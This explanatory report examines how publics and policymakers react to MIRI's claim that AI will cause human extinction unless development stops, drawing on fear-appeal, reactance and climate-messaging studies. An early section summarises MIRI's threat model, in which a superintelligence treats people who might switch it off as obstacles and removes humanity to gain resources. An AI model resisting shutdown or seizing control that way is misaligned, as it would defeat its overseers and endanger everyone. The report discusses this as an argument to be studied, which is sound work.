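# How publics and policymakers respond to the message that AI will cause human extinction unless development stops

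## What the message says and how an audience could react

The extinction-by-default narrative is the claim that advanced AI will kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that worked for two decades on the technical problem of controlling very capable AI, then turned to policy and public persuasion. For years, the idea that AI might end humanity circulated mainly among AI researchers and on a few internet forums. It reached a wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that spread around the world. Senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz reacted to the warning, which Fortune (2026) took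 as a sign that American politicians could now raise the subject without harming their careers.

Advocates of the message expect it to win support for halting AI development, while their critics expect people to laugh at it, or to believe it and despair. Researchers have mostly tested milder wording, typically that AI *could* cause extinction, so how far their results apply to this message depends a good deal on the exact wording each audience heard.

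### The claim and its logic

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and warfare. In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a global suicide bomb that kills its builders along with everyone else. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter online statement, lays out the reasoning step by step.

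No technical limit holds AI at the human level, and AI that helps to build better AI could pass that level quickly. A system able to carry a long, difficult project past every obstacle has to act as though it wants the result, whatever goes on inside it, and people who might switch it off are obstacles. Developers cannot choose what it will want, because they do not write goals into a modern AI. They train a vast network until its behaviour looks right, and many different goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. Nearly all of those goals are easier to reach with more energy and raw material and without rivals. Humans use up resources and could build a competing AI, so the system, without needing any malice, gets rid of them or simply covers the planet with machinery until nothing can live there. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but MIRI argues that tests on a system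 too weak to take over reveal little about one that could, and that the first failure with a strong system would leave no chance to try again.

MIRI calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene. Its research leaders put the probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon.

MIRI wants a worldwide superintelligence ban, a legal prohibition on building AI that far exceeds human abilities, with tight control over the computer chips such AI would require. It has ruled out the alternatives, and its staff doubt that even a well-funded crash programme of safety research would find a solution that works. It argues that if a cautious company stopped, less cautious ones would continue, and that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not bind developers elsewhere. It also rejects waiting for clearer signs, because nobody knows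 where the point of no return lies. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also call for a ban on some research. MIRI thinks the delay might have to last for generations. A pause, a temporary halt to some or all development of advanced AI, is usually a milder demand.

On this view, AI's other dangers do not justify a step as drastic as stopping development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that AI could bring mass surveillance and extreme concentrations of power, but says humanity would probably survive them.

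The two men predict extinction unless development stops, and they insist on that condition. In *Is the situation hopeless?*, also on the book's website, they answer the title question with a flat "No". Campaigners sometimes leave out the condition. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) points to the protest group Stop AI's posters, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Someone who sees only the poster gets a prediction of extinction, with no hint that a ban could prevent it.

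### Milder messages

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

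People who run AI companies could sign because the sentence contains no probability, no date and no demand that anyone stop. The Center kept it short on purpose, explaining in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that people find it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. The sentence is an extinction-risk message: AI could cause human extinction, and the risk deserves priority. MIRI quotes it in *The Problem* and then makes much stronger claims.

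A present-harm message describes harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or damage to children. (Warnings about AI-assisted bioterrorism fit neither category. They concern a future catastrophe, but one that most of humanity would survive.) On a leaflet, the three messages might run like this:

- Extinction-by-default narrative: "If any company or any country builds AI smarter than us, everyone on Earth will die, your children included. Governments must stop it everywhere, now. Nothing else will work."
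- Extinction-risk message: "AI could one day wipe out humanity. Governments should take that danger as seriously as nuclear war."
- Present-harm message: "AI is already costing people their jobs, and chatbots are hurting teenagers. The companies should answer for it."

The extinction-by-default leaflet differs from the extinction-risk leaflet in putting the probability near one, counting the reader's own family among the dead, and leaving only one remedy. Finding that the milder text makes people more concerned is therefore only weak evidence of how they would react to the stronger one. Real statements also fall between the two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That is a much stronger claim than the 2023 sentence, but far below MIRI's figure.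 Statements also vary in delivery. Wennerberg complained that Hubinger gave his estimate in the tone of a fun factoid.

### Mobilization, backlash or dismissal, fatalism

Mobilization means that people who hear the message come to support a halt or act to bring one about, not just that they worry more. Evidence of it would be that people who received the message favour a pause or a ban more than comparable people who did not, or are more likely to write to a legislator, give money or join a campaign.

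Dismissal means that hearers don't take the claim seriously and their views don't change. Backlash, which is worse for the campaigner, means that support for a halt falls below that of people who never heard the message, or that trust in the speaker falls. One possible cause is reactance, which is resistance to feeling pressured or manipulated. Public intellectuals published many dismissals in the autumn of 2026. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes a scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones kill the survivors, under the heading "Really? Really?" Others suspect a motive. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, treats extinction warnings as advertising for the power of the product, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the whole idea a story that the AI industry has imposed. These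 essays show which objections are in circulation, but not how many ordinary hearers share them.

Fatalism is the belief that acting is pointless because the outcome will happen anyway. To find evidence of it, a study would have to show that people who hear the message believe the threat and have either become more inclined to think action useless or stopped acting. Behaviour alone can mislead, because people who dismiss the threat may also do nothing, and only asking what they believe distinguishes them from fatalists. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, the AI researcher François Chollet reports hearing from people who have stopped saving for retirement because they are sure AI will kill them within 10 to 20 years. But he has heard the same from people who expect AI to make everyone rich.

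Distress is a poor sign of fatalism too, since people can be distressed and still join a campaign group. The Decoder describes messages from an online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The people who wrote them described months of grief, lost sleep and panic.

One person can hold both activist and resigned attitudes. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a survey of people in four countries about threats in general, not AI specifically. Almost 80% agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future, and about half agreed that the future looks so grim that we must concentrate on ourselves and those we love, so at least roughly a quarter must have agreed with both. In 2018, Pinker used a survey of this kind to argue that a sense of doom leads to resignation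 (the passage is reproduced in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*). He pointed out that most people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also endorsed the grim statement. The two answers are linked, but gloomy people may simply agree with gloomy statements, and respondents were not given a message to react to.

People's reactions to the message probably depend as much on what they think they can do as on how bad they think things are. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes work by psychologists at the University of British Columbia, who measure beliefs about the end of the world along five dimensions and treat personal control over the outcome as separate from how soon the end will come. In the extinction-by-default narrative, the end is close, and avoiding it requires a treaty among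 great powers. A person reading about this at home may not have much perceived efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can help bring it about.

### From hearing to acting

Before people act on the message, they have to believe the risk is real, worry about it, rank it above other issues, and support a policy that addresses it, and some drop out at each step.

People can believe the message without worrying much about it. More than half of American adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, yet SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) observes that people read such warnings and then open a chatbot to draft an email. This is at most suggestive, since someone can use a chatbot and still fear its successors. Even people who do worry may give the issue low salience, meaning they consider it less important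 than other issues. A voter can find extinction alarming and still choose a candidate based on rent and health care.

Somebody who does put AI at the top of the list may want a different remedy, since the same fear can lead to support for a treaty or for a race. Soares, writing in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), recounts that Vice President J.D. Vance was asked, soon after reading a scenario of AI takeover, whether the US government could pause. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. People who tell a pollster they support a policy may also not work for it, because campaigning takes evenings and one person's share of the result looks tiny. Politicians can be similarly reluctant to act on their views. Soares writes that several members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would endorse it in public.

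If half of the people who reached each of the five steps completed it (an invented figure), one person in 32 would act. That might be enough for a campaign with a very large audience, but it makes a rise in belief, which is the easiest thing to measure, weak evidence of a movement.

People also reach the later steps for other reasons. Opponents of data centres march against AI companies without believing that AI will cause extinction. At a left-wing critic's book talk, Wennerberg asked why these protesters and the extinction campaigners have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. So when people support a pause in a poll, fear of extinction may not be the reason.

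### Why advocates say it and critics wish they wouldn't

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Legislators usually compromise, but MIRI argues that a compromise here would save nobody. It thinks they will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative is the death of everyone, including their children. Many other groups already offer a milder version of the message, and MIRI thinks audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions. It accepted that bluntness might get its people "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

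Soares also argues, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, that a law against deepfakes does nothing to stop superintelligence, so a campaign about deepfakes could achieve all its goals without reducing that danger. He also thinks there is too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the real one. In his 2025 essay for MIRI, he reports that people regularly object that he is an idealist trying to dodge a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness.

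Soares's evidence that candour works comes mostly from the reception of the book before publication. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and Soares concedes that the sample is partly filtered. Nobody sent a milder book to similar people for comparison. Soares had also urged the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to speak openly of extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it was already slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it was too timid because politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admits that the veto fits both readings. He also accepts that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can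 cause backlash, and says that his plea for courage is about content, not tone.

Critics expect the message to cause disbelief, despair or distraction. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It seems to him that sensational voices, using quasi-religious language and calling for extreme action, became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and polarized the issue, which led to gridlock. Amodei heads Anthropic, a company that a halt would stop, though he does regard AI as a serious danger. His criticism also fits the Stop AI poster better than it fits MIRI, which says the outcome is avoidable. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, told his followers that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues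 instead that AI is already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

The two camps have surprisingly similar views on sincerity. Andrew Ng, a prominent opponent of slowing AI down, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who honestly fear extinction. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI, and MIRI refuses to do roughly the same thing.

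People who think a threat is imaginary won't despair over it, but the same message can meet disbelief in some people and cause despair in others. Anecdotes are not enough to measure how much of each a message produces. Random assignment uses chance to decide who receives which message, so that the groups differ on average only in what they read. The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly given a message and people not given it. A representative sample resembles the whole population in its make-up, so its answers approximate what everyone would have said. A poll of a representative sample can show how many people fear extinction, but not what made them afraid. An experiment on unusual volunteers can show that a message changed their minds, but not that it would change the public's. An average can also hide opposing changes. If a leaflet persuades 20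 of every 100 readers to support a ban and another 20 to stop supporting it, the treatment effect on support is zero.

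## Fear appeals in theory and in health experiments

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat to the audience. Cigarette packet warnings are fear appeals, and so is the extinction-by-default narrative. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly about health. Typically they assign people at random to read either a frightening message about a threat such as lung cancer or a milder one, and then ask what the readers intend to do. The threat in these experiments is to one person's body, often from that person's own habits, which is very different from human extinction. But both kinds of message describe a coming disaster and one particular action that will prevent it.

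### Danger control and fear control

The first theorists thought of fear as a drive, like hunger, and expected a moderate amount to work best, because too little would leave people unmoved and too much would make them shut the message out. Experiments gave this theory little support, and researchers dropped it in the 1970s, according to the history in Allen and Witte (2004), *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*. In 1970 Howard Leventhal had suggested that frightened people may deal with the danger or with their own fear, as two separate processes, but he never worked out when they would do which. Kim Witte, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to answer that question. Health researchers still use it, for instance in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 paper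 on college students.

According to Witte, people who encounter a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). *Extended parallel process model (EPPM) in evaluating lung Cancer risk perception*, which applies the model to older smokers, illustrates severity with "Lung Cancer can kill me" and susceptibility with a smoker's belief that he will develop the disease in his lifetime. If the threat seems trivial or improbable, people ignore the message without appraising it further.

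If a threat seems real, people become afraid, and fear pushes them to consider whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When the message lacks this information, they rely on past experience and what they already believe.

Someone who answers yes to both thinks about how to reduce the danger and usually adopts the recommendation. Witte calls this danger control. Someone who answers no to either concludes that fighting the danger is futile and tries to reduce the fear instead. Allen and Witte describe three forms of this fear control: denial (it won't happen to me), defensive avoidance (it's too frightening, so I won't think about it) and reactance (they're trying to persuade me, so I'll ignore them). Perceived threat therefore determines whether people respond at all, and perceived efficacy determines whether they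 try to control the danger or their fear.

Listeners who seem not to believe in a threat may instead be avoiding the subject because it frightens them. Disbelievers need better evidence, but frightened listeners need a better way to escape the threat, and more frightening material would probably make them avoid the subject more. Allen and Witte therefore advise campaigners to measure denial and avoidance as well as persuasion.

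### The smoker and the citizen

Witte also devised a rough way to estimate whether a person will respond with danger control or fear control. The person rates threat and efficacy on the same scale, and the researcher subtracts threat from efficacy. A positive score suggests danger control, and a negative score suggests fear control. The table uses invented ratings from 1 to 5. Threat is severity plus susceptibility, and efficacy is response efficacy plus self-efficacy.

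| Hearer | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker who hears only that smoking kills | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 − 9 = −2 |
| Same smoker, with nicotine patches and a helpline | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 − 9 = +1 |
| Citizen who believes that only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Citizen who finds the whole idea far-fetched | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

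A nicotine patch and a helpline number can quickly give confidence to a smoker who knows that quitting works but doubts they can do it. A citizen may think that a halt to AI development would save everyone but has no way to bring one about.

A campaigner could reply that the citizen only has to write to a legislator, not sign a treaty. That raises self-efficacy to 5, since almost anyone can write a letter, but response efficacy drops, because it now depends on whether one letter will help to stop AI development in Washington and Beijing. To raise the total, the campaigner would have to show that letters have changed legislators' votes before, or that rival powers have kept to comparable treaties.

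The subtraction makes sense only for people who have already accepted the threat. The sceptical citizen in the last row has a negative score but no fear to control. The subtraction also implies that more threat always makes matters worse for a person whose efficacy stays the same, but the experiments don't support that, at least on average.

### What happens on average

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Most meta-analyses of fear appeals report this average as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. At *d* = 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect. Some report a correlation, *r*, instead. For effects of about this size, doubling *r* gives roughly the equivalent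 *d*.

Witte tested her own model with Mike Allen in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), and their later French paper is an abridged version of it. Peters, Ruiter and Kok's *Threatening communication* (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, covered the widest range of studies. Bigsby and Dolores Albarracín, the senior researcher on that project, then examined efficacy more closely in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022).

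| Review | Evidence | Average effect of fear appeals | What efficacy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | *r* = .14 on attitudes, .11 on intentions, .15 on behaviour | Higher efficacy added to persuasion; no significant interaction with threat |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Depended on efficacy | *d* = 0.31 on behaviour when efficacy was high; no effect when it was low |
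| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | *d* = 0.29 | *d* = 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | *d* = 0.31 | *d* = 0.35 with a statement that the remedy works, 0.18 with no such information |

Bigsby and Albarracín started from Tannenbaum's list of studies and kept more than half of it, so the two reviews' similar averages are not independent confirmation.

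Allen and Witte also found that stronger fear appeals increased defensive responses (denial, avoidance and reactance; *r* = .20) more than they increased any measure of persuasion. The most defensive people were the least persuaded, and messages that conveyed less efficacy produced more defensiveness. These findings fit Witte's model. It fits less well with the finding that people who received a strong threat with weak efficacy were still more persuaded, on average, than people who received a weak threat with weak efficacy. A message can evidently make some readers defensive and still persuade the group as a whole.

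More fear did not always mean more persuasion. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level of fear with the middle one in 21 samples that had at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.34 to 0.24. They concluded that beyond a certain point, extra fear neither helps nor hurts. If the same is true of AI, changing the message from "AI could wipe out humanity" to "AI will kill everyone" may not make it more persuasive. But the interval is wide enough to include a modest gain or a modest loss, and none of the experiments used a message as extreme as human extinction.

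Bigsby and Albarracín point to recent work in which the relation between fear and persuasion follows a curve when the same person is studied over time, although it follows a straight line when different people are compared. Too few researchers have tracked individuals this way to allow a meta-analysis.

In Tannenbaum's data, messages that stressed only the audience's own susceptibility had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.23 for those that stressed only severity, although the two confidence intervals overlap. In one Dutch study, all readers were given the lifetime odds of breast cancer, but only some were told, in effect, that they ran the risk too. The extinction-by-default narrative already describes the most severe outcome possible. Its line about the reader's own children adds a sense of susceptibility, provided that the reader believes it.

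Bigsby and Albarracín found that only one kind of efficacy message made a clear difference, a plain statement that the recommended action works. Telling people that they could do it added nothing measurable. If this holds, it is encouraging for MIRI, which says that a halt would prevent extinction but has more trouble showing an individual how to bring one about. However, only one study in the collection tested self-efficacy separately while measuring intentions or behaviour, a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux. In Tannenbaum's tabulation, its fear appeal had the largest effect (1.42) on women who received no efficacy message and a slightly negative one (−0.11) on those told only that they could do it. With 40 people in each comparison, this odd pattern is probably noise.

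Even less is known about messages that cast doubt on a remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín found just 17 comparisons that tested such messages, including a warning that readers could catch HIV even while using a condom. Researchers tend to consider it unethical to lower people's efficacy deliberately. MIRI's message raises efficacy by promising that one remedy will work and lowers it by arguing that all the easier ones will fail. No message in the dataset combines the two.

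Newer reviews have added more studies on intentions than on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information and talk about the subject. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, of tetanus vaccine, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to uptake.

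### Why the reviewers disagree about backfire

Announcing the 2015 results in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. She also called the effect small and no panacea. Two years later Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) replied, in an article subtitled *The false belief in fear appeals*, that frightening people changes their behaviour only in rare circumstances. *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, one of seven commentaries that followed, reduces Kok and colleagues' case to two premises, that no convincing experiment shows fear working on people who doubt their ability to change, and that smokers are such people.

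Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each team included. Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted any experiment that exposed one group to more frightening material than another and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and they averaged these outcomes when a study measured more than one. They estimated the effect of efficacy statements by comparing studies whose messages included one with studies whose messages did not. Those studies could differ in many other ways, such as the disease or the audience, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.21 is a correlation across studies.

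Peters and colleagues included only experiments that randomly assigned people to all four combinations of high or low threat and high or low efficacy, and then recorded their behaviour. This design is a much better test of Witte's theory because it isolates how efficacy changes the effect of threat. However, only six studies from decades of research met these criteria, so one more study could change the result a good deal.

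The outcome measured also matters, because people can change an attitude while sitting in a laboratory, but changing behaviour takes effort over weeks. In Tannenbaum's data, messages that raised only severity had clearly positive effects on attitudes and intentions, but the interval for behaviour included zero (−0.08 to 0.42). For AI, the broad review is therefore more useful to a campaigner who wants people to tell pollsters they favour a ban, while the narrow review, which is less encouraging, is more useful to one who wants people to give up evenings to campaign for it.

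The two teams also mean different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum's team uses the term for messages that contain no statement about efficacy, while Kok's team uses it for people who do not think they can take the recommended action. Somebody who already knows how to use a condom needs no efficacy statement to act on a warning about HIV. Both teams can therefore be right, because a fear appeal without such a statement can work well on a confident audience and fail on a discouraged one. They agree that fear has at best small effects on people with little sense of efficacy, unless something raises that sense.

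Fear appeals can often fail even when their average effect is above zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that chance could not explain most of the variation between their samples (85%), and some individual results were negative. In an experiment on bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, one message said it would be easy to ask someone for help, and another warned that admitting the problem to a stranger would be pretty difficult. The fear appeal's effect was 1.40 with the encouraging message and −0.60 with the discouraging one, but each comparison had only 22 people. A larger anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella, with more than 270 people in each comparison, found an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high and −0.01 when it was low. The larger study seems more informative to me, and in it fear without efficacy had no effect, so the appeal failed but did not backfire.

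### Resistance to pressure

Witte treats reactance as one way of coping with fear. In the psychologist Jack Brehm's older theory, from 1966, reactance does not require fear. When a message threatens a freedom people believe they have, they become motivated to restore it. They may do the forbidden thing, argue against the message or think less of the speaker. Experimenters usually keep the argument the same and change the wording. One group reads "you must stop drinking" and another reads "you might consider drinking less".

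The two theories suggest that a campaigner should offer a better remedy if people resist because they feel helpless, but use less commanding language if they resist because they feel ordered around. Results on how much reactance harms persuasion have been inconsistent, and researchers have measured it in different ways. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 10,658 participants to resolve these differences for health messages.

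The demand for a superintelligence ban may provoke less reactance than a health warning does. A smoker who quits loses something every day, whereas a ban would restrict companies and governments and take away nothing that most readers now have. People who build AI or have invested in it do stand to lose something. The tone could also provoke reactance, because "Nothing else will work" leaves a reader no room to disagree. Soares's distinction between content and tone applies here, because a campaigner can predict extinction without ordering the reader to accept the prediction.

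### Reminders of death

Terror management theory concerns messages that bring death to mind. Its founders, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, argued in the 1980s that people control their fear of death by valuing themselves and by believing in a culture that will outlast them. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that culture and judge its critics more harshly. In an early experiment, municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a hypothetical prostitute. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average bail of $455, while the others set an average of $50.

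Applied to AI, the theory suggests that people who read that everyone may die might cling harder to their nation and prefer winning a race with China to signing a treaty with it. Nobody has shown this, and the theory's basic finding is itself in doubt. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments reported a substantial average effect (*r* = .35), but small studies and selective publication can inflate such an average. Many Labs 4, a replication project whose final report covered 17 laboratories and about 1,550 participants, repeated a classic experiment in which Americans write about death and then rate essays for and against the United States. It found no effect, whether or not the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory disputed how the project had handled its smaller samples.

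Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory on fear appeals, 89 of which used the word "death". The theory predicts that mentioning death will backfire when the message asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as a tan. The average effect in such cases was −0.11, compared with 0.48 when the message did not mention death. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the confidence intervals overlap and the 0.48 comes from only six samples, so the team counted the prediction as unsupported. On this evidence, campaigners have little reason to avoid the word "death" or to expect the theory to explain how people react to extinction warnings.

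### From quitting smoking to stopping AI

A person who stops smoking lowers their own risk of cancer even if nobody else stops, but no one can lower their own risk from superintelligence without lowering everyone else's. Covid-19 rules were somewhat closer to this situation because they worked best when most people followed them. Even so, a worried person could lower their own risk by staying at home, and *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* illustrates susceptibility with a question about individual risk, "How likely am I to contract COVID-19?"

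Health campaigners also start with a threat that their audience accepts. Few smokers deny that lung cancer exists, but many people who hear that AI will kill everyone doubt that it could. Under Witte's model, these people will stop at the first appraisal, that of the threat, without going on to consider efficacy, so efficacy statements would not affect them.

Few experiments have tested fear appeals on environmental and social topics, which are the closest to politics. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for these topics, close to zero, across 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues had earlier found 0.24 across 13 samples, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes and adjusted for the kind of efficacy information in each message, which may explain some of the difference. Experiments on climate messages offer a closer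 comparison than either average.

The kind of action a campaigner asks for probably matters too. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as when they recommended a repeated one, such as exercising (0.21). By analogy, they may be better at getting people to sign a petition than to spend years campaigning for a treaty. Tannenbaum and colleagues caution that the two sets of studies may differ in other ways.

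The settings were also artificial. The average participant in Tannenbaum's samples was 23 years old, and in 194 of the samples the researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. Allen and Witte note that participants had to pay attention, whereas television viewers might change the channel. Political audiences also hear from the other side, so a voter who reads an extinction warning may soon read a claim that it is a sales pitch.

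Frightening people is easier than changing what they think or do. In the 71 samples where Tannenbaum's team could check, fear appeals raised reported fear by one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00), more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road-safety experiments, also reports a large effect on fear (*r* = .64). It quotes the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who observed that you cannot tell from the onset of fear whether people will sell their stocks, listen to the weather report or start running.

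Public health researchers have had little need to study collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed by acting together, because people can do most of what these researchers recommend on their own. None of the four reviews coded messages for it. A campaign for a worldwide halt would have to persuade people that millions of others will join in and that governments will listen, and the health experiments give no estimate of how much difference these beliefs would make.

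## Experiments on messages of climate catastrophe

Climate change is the closest well-tested comparison for the message that AI will cause human extinction unless development stops. In both cases, nobody can escape the danger alone, and the remedy depends on governments that do not trust each other. Researchers have also measured how climate messages affect support for laws, which the health experiments had little reason to do.

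Climate change differs from AI extinction in ways that limit the comparison. People can already see burnt forests and flooded streets, but superintelligence has not yet caused any deaths. Climate harm grows gradually, so a country that cuts its emissions late still prevents some of it, whereas in MIRI's account a halt to AI development that comes too late prevents nothing. Climate campaigners can offer dozens of partial remedies, from wind farms to train travel, while MIRI offers only the halt. Climate campaigners can also say that 99% of climate scientists agree on the cause of warming, but AI researchers disagree about whether AI will cause extinction.

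### How bad and how certain

A message can be severe without being fatalistic. "Heat could make whole countries uninhabitable" is severe but leaves the outcome open, while "It is too late to stop the climate collapsing" is also fatalistic. In *I have no future*, Stuart (2025) uses "climate doomism" only for the belief that it is too late, but many researchers call any very gloomy message "doom", so a study of "doom" messages may not have tested fatalistic ones.

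Listeners who miss the "unless" in the extinction-by-default narrative, or who think governments will never agree to halt AI development, hear that it is too late to prevent extinction.

### Dire warnings and disbelief

The best-known evidence that dire climate messages backfire comes from Feinberg and Willer (2011), who argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that such messages threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Someone who thinks people get what they deserve has trouble accepting that innocent children will suffer for other people's emissions, and may doubt the warning instead.

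In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students rated statements about whether the world is just, such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice". They then read a news article that opened with data from the UN's climate panel. For half of them the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the rest it ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. The apocalyptic ending made readers more sceptical about global warming, especially those who believed strongly in a just world. Readers with that strong belief became less sceptical after the ending about solutions.

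The second experiment was designed to change the belief itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half were given sentences saying that justice will prevail, and the other half sentences saying that it often will not. All of them also watched videos warning about global warming, and the first group was more sceptical.

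These articles were much milder than the claim that everyone will die. One ending described a catastrophe and the other a way out, so either the horror or the missing remedy could have caused the disbelief. If the missing remedy caused it, the result is evidence against the approach of the Stop AI poster, but only weak evidence against that of MIRI, which always names a remedy. However, the remedy in the articles was new technology, which is comforting and requires nothing of the reader, unlike a worldwide ban on a technology.

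The finding is shaky. Ten years later, both researchers co-wrote *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which describes the original studies as underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to detect an effect reliably. The team proposed replications with 6,860 people. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) reports five replication studies, with 3,216 participants, that found only limited evidence for three other highly cited strategies.

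Some evidence that frightening messages work has also failed to replicate. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and become more willing to engage in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample and found neither effect.

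Fear may be harder to use effectively in pictures than in articles. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies, one of climate images and one of climate icons. Frightening pictures attracted attention but left people feeling less able to do anything, and fear was generally poor at getting people personally engaged. The extended parallel process model would predict this, because a photograph of a disaster increases the perceived threat without explaining how to respond to it. A campaign poster has the same problem, whereas a book has room to explain a response.

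### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They asked behavioural scientists to propose messages, chose eleven, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them or to a passage from *Great Expectations*.

| Intervention | What participants read or did |
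|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Read alarming facts about the effects of climate change, and rated their emotions before and after |
| Psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote about how climate change would affect them |
| Future self | Read a warning about the year 2100 and wrote to themselves from the year 2030 |
| Letter to future generations | Wrote to a child who would read the letter around 2055 |
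| Effective collective action | Read about campaigns that had succeeded |
| Working together | Read a flier inviting them to join others in cutting emissions |
| Dynamic norms | Read that more and more people are taking action |
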